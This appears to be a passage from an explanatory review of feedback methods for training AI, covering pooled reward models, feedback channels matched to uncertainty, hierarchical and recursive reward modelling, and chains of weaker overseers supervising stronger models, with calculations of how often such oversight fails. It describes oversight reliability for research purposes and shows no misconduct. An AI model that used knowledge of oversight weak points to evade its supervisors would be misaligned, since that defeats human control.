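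Richer feedback therefore exposes errors when a program, a measurement or a better-informed person can check its details, but training on unchecked details adds errors. A second reader isn't always a good enough check. The programmers in *FindTheFlaws* missed three quarters of the wrong reasons. Detail also doesn't help if all the raters have the same limited view, since a hundred people watching the robot hand from the same angle could all wrongly praise its grip.

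The experiments above don't test this directly. Most measure whether people choose the right answer with different kinds of help, not whether their mistakes change with the kind of feedback they give. *FindTheFlaws* comes closest, because it measures both verdicts and explanations, but it doesn't train a system on either. A direct test would randomly assign raters to give labels, comparisons, marks or critiques on the same outputs with known faults, allow them equal time, and compare the systems trained on each kind of feedback.

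In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues call the cognitive and social properties of human judgements in AI training "strikingly under-examined". The five bottlenecks they identify include biased judgement, limited attention, the difficulty of checking work beyond one's expertise, and conflict between people's values. Raters who disagree about what a good answer is can all report their views accurately, so more time and more detailed comments wouldn't make their feedback agree.

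## Combining channels and stacking them in levels

Developers can pool several feedback channels in one reward function or choose a channel to suit each problem. They can also stack channels, so that feedback at one level supports judgement at the next. Of the three, only stacking is meant to extend supervision to outputs too large for any rater to judge.

### Pooling six kinds of feedback

Earlier experiments had combined two or three channels. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on six channels, using ten simulated environments. In six of the environments, a body learns to run, walk, hop or swim. Of the other four, one involves a robot arm and three involve driving.

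Four of the channels were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. The fifth, a description, scored a type of situation rather than a particular clip. For example, a description might say that "leaning forward at high speed is good". The sixth compared two such types. A program that knew the true reward produced the scores and comparisons, and previously trained expert systems supplied the demonstrations and corrections.

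Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally worked best, although demonstrations did best for the swimming body. Other channels matched or beat ordinary comparisons across the environments, but ordinary comparisons still worked relatively well with less feedback. The simulation probably overstates how well descriptions work, because each one gave the average true reward for a group of similar moments, which a person would struggle to estimate. Each comparison only showed which of two 50-step clips had the higher total reward.

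To pool the channels, Metz and colleagues trained the six reward models separately and averaged their predictions. The models use different scales, so each prediction is first standardised:

r̂(s, a) = (1/6) Σₖ (r̂ₖ(s, a) − μₖ)/σₖ,

where r̂ₖ is the reward that model k predicts for action a in situation s, and μₖ and σₖ are the running mean and standard deviation of that model's predictions. A second version gives more weight to models that are more certain about the current step.

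The mixture matched the best single channel for one running body, but for one of the walking bodies it did no better than the average channel, and sometimes worse. It also had the advantage of roughly six times as much feedback, because each of its reward models had learned from its own set of about 10,000 messages.

A smaller preliminary trial suggests that the choice of channels matters. Every pair without corrections scored higher than either of its channels alone, while adding corrections, the weakest channel in that trial, usually lowered the score.

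Averaging can go wrong because a bad reward model still affects the result. Suppose action A is better than action B. The models trained on comparisons and ratings each favour A by 1 point, but the model trained on corrections favours B by 3. The average then favours B by a third of a point. The robot in the rug example multiplied probabilities instead, so a message that couldn't separate two reward functions left their relative odds unchanged. Two unrankable channels leave less ambiguity together than either does alone, but that theorem concerns reward functions that fit both kinds of feedback, and an average of two reward functions may fit neither.

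Developers can't easily identify bad reward models by checking their accuracy. For a four-legged body, the learned rewards correlated strongly with the true ones, but the trained system performed poorly. For a humanoid body, rewards learned from demonstrations correlated weakly with the true ones, yet the trained system was nearly as good as the expert.

When the feedback comes from people, the channels may also contradict each other. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that the preferences implied by ratings of answers disagreed with rankings of the same answers in 58% of cases for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5. Disagreement can exceed half because two answers may get the same rating. Even so, a reward model trained on both ratings and rankings would often receive conflicting signals about the same pair of answers.

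### Choosing a channel for each problem

Developers can avoid some of these conflicts by collecting only one kind of feedback on each problem. In *Diverse AI Feedback For Large Language Model Alignment*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this with critiques, rewritten answers and comparisons. They trained Vicuna-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using feedback from GPT-3.5 rather than people on 30,000 question answering, dialogue and summarisation problems.

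The method turns each kind of feedback into a pair of answers, one preferred to the other. After a critique, Vicuna revises its answer, and the revision is preferred to the original. For a rewrite, GPT-3.5 improves Vicuna's answer directly. For a comparison, GPT-3.5 chooses between two of Vicuna's answers.

Yu and colleagues measured how much each pair could teach by its information gain, H(p) − H(p*), where

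H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Here p is the probability that the current model chooses one answer over the other, and p* is the same probability for an ideal model. If the current model is undecided, p is 0.5 and H(p) is 1 bit. If the ideal model would choose the better answer 90% of the time, H(p*) is 0.47 bits and the gain is 0.53 bits.

They calculated the gain for 500 problems and sorted the problems by how uncertain Vicuna was about the words of its answer. Critiques gained slightly more than the other channels on the least uncertain third, rewrites gained the most on the middle third, and comparisons gained the most on the most uncertain third. The paper's examples suggest that this is because Vicuna can act on a critique when it handles a problem confidently, but two of its answers then tend to be alike, so choosing between them teaches little. On harder problems, its revisions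 get worse relative to GPT-3.5's rewrites, and its answers differ more in quality.

The researchers then gave each third of the 30,000 problems the channel that had gained the most. The table shows average scores from an independent reward model, which gave the original Vicuna 0.456:

| Feedback | Training with a reward model | Training directly on the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques only | 0.683 | 0.689 |
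| Rewrites only | 0.708 | 0.694 |
| Comparisons only | 0.731 | 0.798 |
| A random channel for each problem | 0.695 | 0.724 |
| All three channels for every problem | 0.662 | 0.671 |
| Channel matched to uncertainty | 0.836 | 1.010 |
| The reverse matching | 0.639 | 0.665 |

Using all three channels on every problem tripled the feedback but scored lower than any single channel. The reverse matching, with comparisons on the easiest third and critiques on the hardest, did even worse. Matching by type of task scored 0.775, compared with 0.872 for matching by uncertainty.

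The reward model that produced these scores had also helped to calculate the information gains, so the scores could favour the matched version. But six researchers who compared answers to 300 test prompts also preferred it more often. With direct training, they preferred the matched version in 51.4% of cases and the version trained only on comparisons in 19.1%. With a reward model, the figures were 33.8% and 17.9%.

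The best matching could be different for human feedback. Vicuna's uncertainty indicates what Vicuna can learn from, not what a person can judge, and a model can be confident about a question that its rater doesn't understand. Writing a critique also takes people longer than making a comparison, so this scheme would use the slower feedback on the problems where the model is most confident. A stronger model might be able to use critiques on harder problems too.

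### Judging the parts and the plan

The earlier procedure, which sorts programs by comparisons and then uses a few labels to locate a cut-off, is a simple form of stacking. Large outputs need a more elaborate form. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one part of a system sets goals and other parts carry them out. Yan and Lipton (2024), in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what kinds of feedback such a system needs if raters can only judge outputs below a certain size.

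Suppose a system has to write a 1,000-word essay in favour of a new tram line. A planner chooses ten arguments in turn, and a drafter writes 100 words on each. In the theory, a task has Hₕ goals with Hₗ steps each, and a rater can judge at most the larger of Hₕ and Hₗ steps at once. Here Hₕ is 10 and Hₗ is 100, so a rater can judge one paragraph or an outline of ten arguments, but not the whole essay.

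With numerical ratings, feedback on the paragraphs is enough, because the drafter learns from each paragraph's ratings and the planner learns from their sum. But a paragraph can be well written without making the planned argument, which leaves the next paragraph without its premise. Yan and Lipton therefore add a bonus for reaching the goal that is at least twice the number of steps in the whole task. For a 1,000-word essay in which each word can earn up to 1 point, the bonus is at least 2,000 points, more than the essay could otherwise earn.

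They prove that, with this bonus, the reward lost while learning the whole task is at most roughly the sum of the losses on the separate parts, plus a term that grows with the square root of the number of attempts. Because the losses add rather than multiply, if each of the ten paragraphs falls 2 points short of the best possible version, the essay falls about 20 points short.

Comparisons of paragraphs may not be enough. Suppose the planner has to choose between an argument about cost and one about safety, and the drafter has written two versions of each:

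| Argument | Reward for version 1 | Reward for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 40 | 50 |
| Safety | 60 | 70 |

A rater who compares versions of the same argument prefers version 2 both times. If the safety versions were worth 20 and 30 instead, the rater's preferences would be the same, but cost would be the better argument. Even a reward model that recovers the 10-point differences exactly therefore gives the planner no basis for choosing between the arguments. With the original values, a planner that chooses cost loses 20 points on each essay, however many versions of each argument the rater compares. Chatbot answers have the same problem when raters compare only answers to the same request, because the zero point of each request's scores is then arbitrary.

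The rater therefore also has to compare plans, which are short enough to judge. Yan and Lipton consider asking the rater either how good each plan would be if the current drafter carried it out, or how good it would be if every paragraph were written perfectly. The second question is easier because the rater doesn't have to consider the drafter's abilities, but the answer can be misleading. For example, the safety argument might be worth 90 points if written perfectly but only 45 from the current drafter, while the cost argument would be worth 80 and 70.

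This bias shrinks as the drafter improves, but it slows learning. If Nₗ is the number of paragraph comparisons and Nₕ the number of plan comparisons, the bounds on the final shortfall shrink in line with

- Nₗ^(−1/2) + Nₕ^(−1/2) if the rater judges plans by how the current drafter would carry them out,
- Nₗ^(−1/4) + Nₕ^(−1/2) if the rater imagines perfect paragraphs.

To halve the first term, the developer needs four times as many paragraph comparisons in the first case and 16 times as many in the second.

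Paragraph comparisons are enough if the two arguments differ only in qualities that also vary between versions of the same paragraph, such as clarity and use of evidence. The system can then learn how much the rater values each quality and work out which plan is better. In that case, Yan and Lipton advise against collecting comparisons of plans.

The paper's results assume that someone already knows a good way to divide the task and that the drafter can achieve every goal. The guarantee compares the system only with the best one that uses the same division, so it doesn't protect against a bad outline format. The paper contains no experiments.

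### Recursive reward modelling

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike and colleagues proposed another form of stacking, recursive reward modelling. As Recchia and colleagues describe it, models that have learned to predict human preferences give feedback to other models, and increasingly capable reward models help to train increasingly powerful systems. For a long report on the tram line, this could work as follows:

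1. Raters judge whether a source supports a single claim, and a reward model learns from their judgements.
2. The developer uses this reward model to train an assistant that checks sources.
3. Raters judge whole reports with the assistant's help, and a second reward model learns from these judgements.
4. The developer uses the second reward model to train a report writer, which can then help raters judge harder work, such as a transport plan for the whole region.

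Leike gives the motivation in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. AI systems can do harder tasks each year, but people's ability to evaluate those tasks doesn't improve with them. Leike expects ordinary RLHF to start failing once the tasks are too hard for people to evaluate reliably, so AI would have to help them evaluate the results.

The result that losses add up instead of multiplying may not apply here, because Yan and Lipton assume that people judge every part directly, whereas in recursive reward modelling each level relies on the levels below it. If a judgement is right only when every level is correct, and each level is correct 95% of the time, the final judgement is right 77% of the time with five levels and 60% with ten. If the assistant from step 2 accepts a certain kind of false claim, the second reward model may learn to accept it too, and collecting more human judgements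 with the same assistant won't remove the error.

With fewer levels, each level has to supervise a system much stronger than itself, so using fewer isn't always safer. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies this trade-off for a chain in which trusted models oversee a stronger model, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The paper treats oversight as a game and rates the players on the Elo scale. It tests this approach on four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code, and derives the number of levels that gives the best chance of success.

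A simplified calculation shows why there is a best number. Suppose an overseer succeeds 91% of the time against an equally capable system and 50% of the time against one that is 400 points stronger, as the Elo formula implies if overseeing gives a 400-point advantage. The final system is 800 points stronger than the first overseer, and each level's success is independent of the others:

| Levels | Gap at each level | Chance that one level succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
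|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Four levels work best here, but the chain still fails two times out of three. A larger advantage for the overseer would raise the chance of success and could change the best number of levels.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Developers can also divide supervision among people instead of dividing the task. In the design from *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, each possible answer belongs to one specialist's field. For each question, the developer picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer in their field is right. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, and a "no" rules out one option. Random selection makes each wrong option equally likely to be ruled out, which the accuracy formula requires.

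Ruling out an option is less informative than giving the right answer. If the system's true accuracy is A and each question has K options, matching the precision of one ordinary label takes

1 + (K − 2)/A

rule-outs. With four options and an accuracy of 70%, that is about 3.9. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, it is 71.

The developer can combine the estimates from both kinds of answer, giving more weight to the more precise one. Suppose 400 four-option questions produce 100 ordinary labels and 300 rule-outs, and the system's accuracy is 70%. The labels alone give an estimate with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, and the rule-outs alone give one with a standard error of 5.2 points. Weighting the labels' estimate at 56% and the rule-outs' at 44% reduces the standard error to 3.4 points.

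The experiments showed a similar improvement. On medical abstracts, the standard error fell from 0.96 points with ordinary labels to 0.73 with the combination. On financial reports from 16 industries, where rule-outs give less information, it fell only from 2.9 to 2.6.

The researchers also used accuracy estimates based on rule-outs to guide an automatic search for better ways of organising AI agents. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on science questions, mathematics and medical abstracts, though some of the gain may come from the search itself rather than from the rule-outs.

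No specialists took part in these experiments. The researchers generated the rule-outs from known answers, so every "no" was correct. Real specialists may be unsure, and their fields may overlap. The method also needs a fixed list of possible answers, though the paper suggests that some open problems can be turned into a choice from such a list. For example, engineers looking for a fault in a large program could each say whether it lies in their own component.

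### Steering a large task through small choices

The methods so far collect feedback on outputs or answers. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, collect it before the system starts the main work. Their test case is a person without software expertise who wants a website and begins with a request such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform". The system then proceeds as follows:

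1. It divides the project into a tree of topics, such as core functions, business rules and visual design.
2. For one topic at a time, it asks the user to choose from or rank a few options. The user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know".
3. It summarises the answers and revises the rest of the tree to take them into account.
4. When no topics are left, it writes a detailed requirements document that a coding system can follow.

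A single choice among four options conveys at most 2 bits, but thirty such choices can convey up to 60, and the user never has to judge the whole document.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on 37 projects based on real websites. An AI model that knew the intended requirements played the user, and another model checked what share of them appeared in the final document:

| Model that wrote the document | No conversation | Free conversation | Tree of choices |
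|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

The paper's headline gain of 54% is the tree's improvement over Gemini's free-conversation result, the worst in the table. Compared with no conversation, the tree's gain is 19% for Gemini and only about 4% for Claude.

In a test on core functions, limiting users to simple choices improved the score by 4.7%, and also carrying earlier answers through the tree raised the improvement to 11.7%. Much of the benefit therefore came from using each answer to shape later questions. The evidence from real users is limited to one non-expert who worked through ten projects with GPT-5. The documents matched the intended requirements better as the user answered more questions.

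The user's answers can also train the system to ask better questions. Zhou and colleagues penalised a smaller model for each "don't care" answer, and its average score rose from 52.7% to 53.6%. Adding rewards from an evaluator that knew the intended requirements raised the score to 55.9%. The penalty needs no expert, but it measures only whether a question interests the user, not whether the user understands the consequences of the answer.

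Early mistakes can spread through the tree. If a user who wants a private family cookbook accidentally chooses "public recipes", later questions may cover moderation and advertising instead of family accounts. Zhou and colleagues warn that accumulated preferences can amplify such misunderstandings, and they don't intend the method for safety-critical work.
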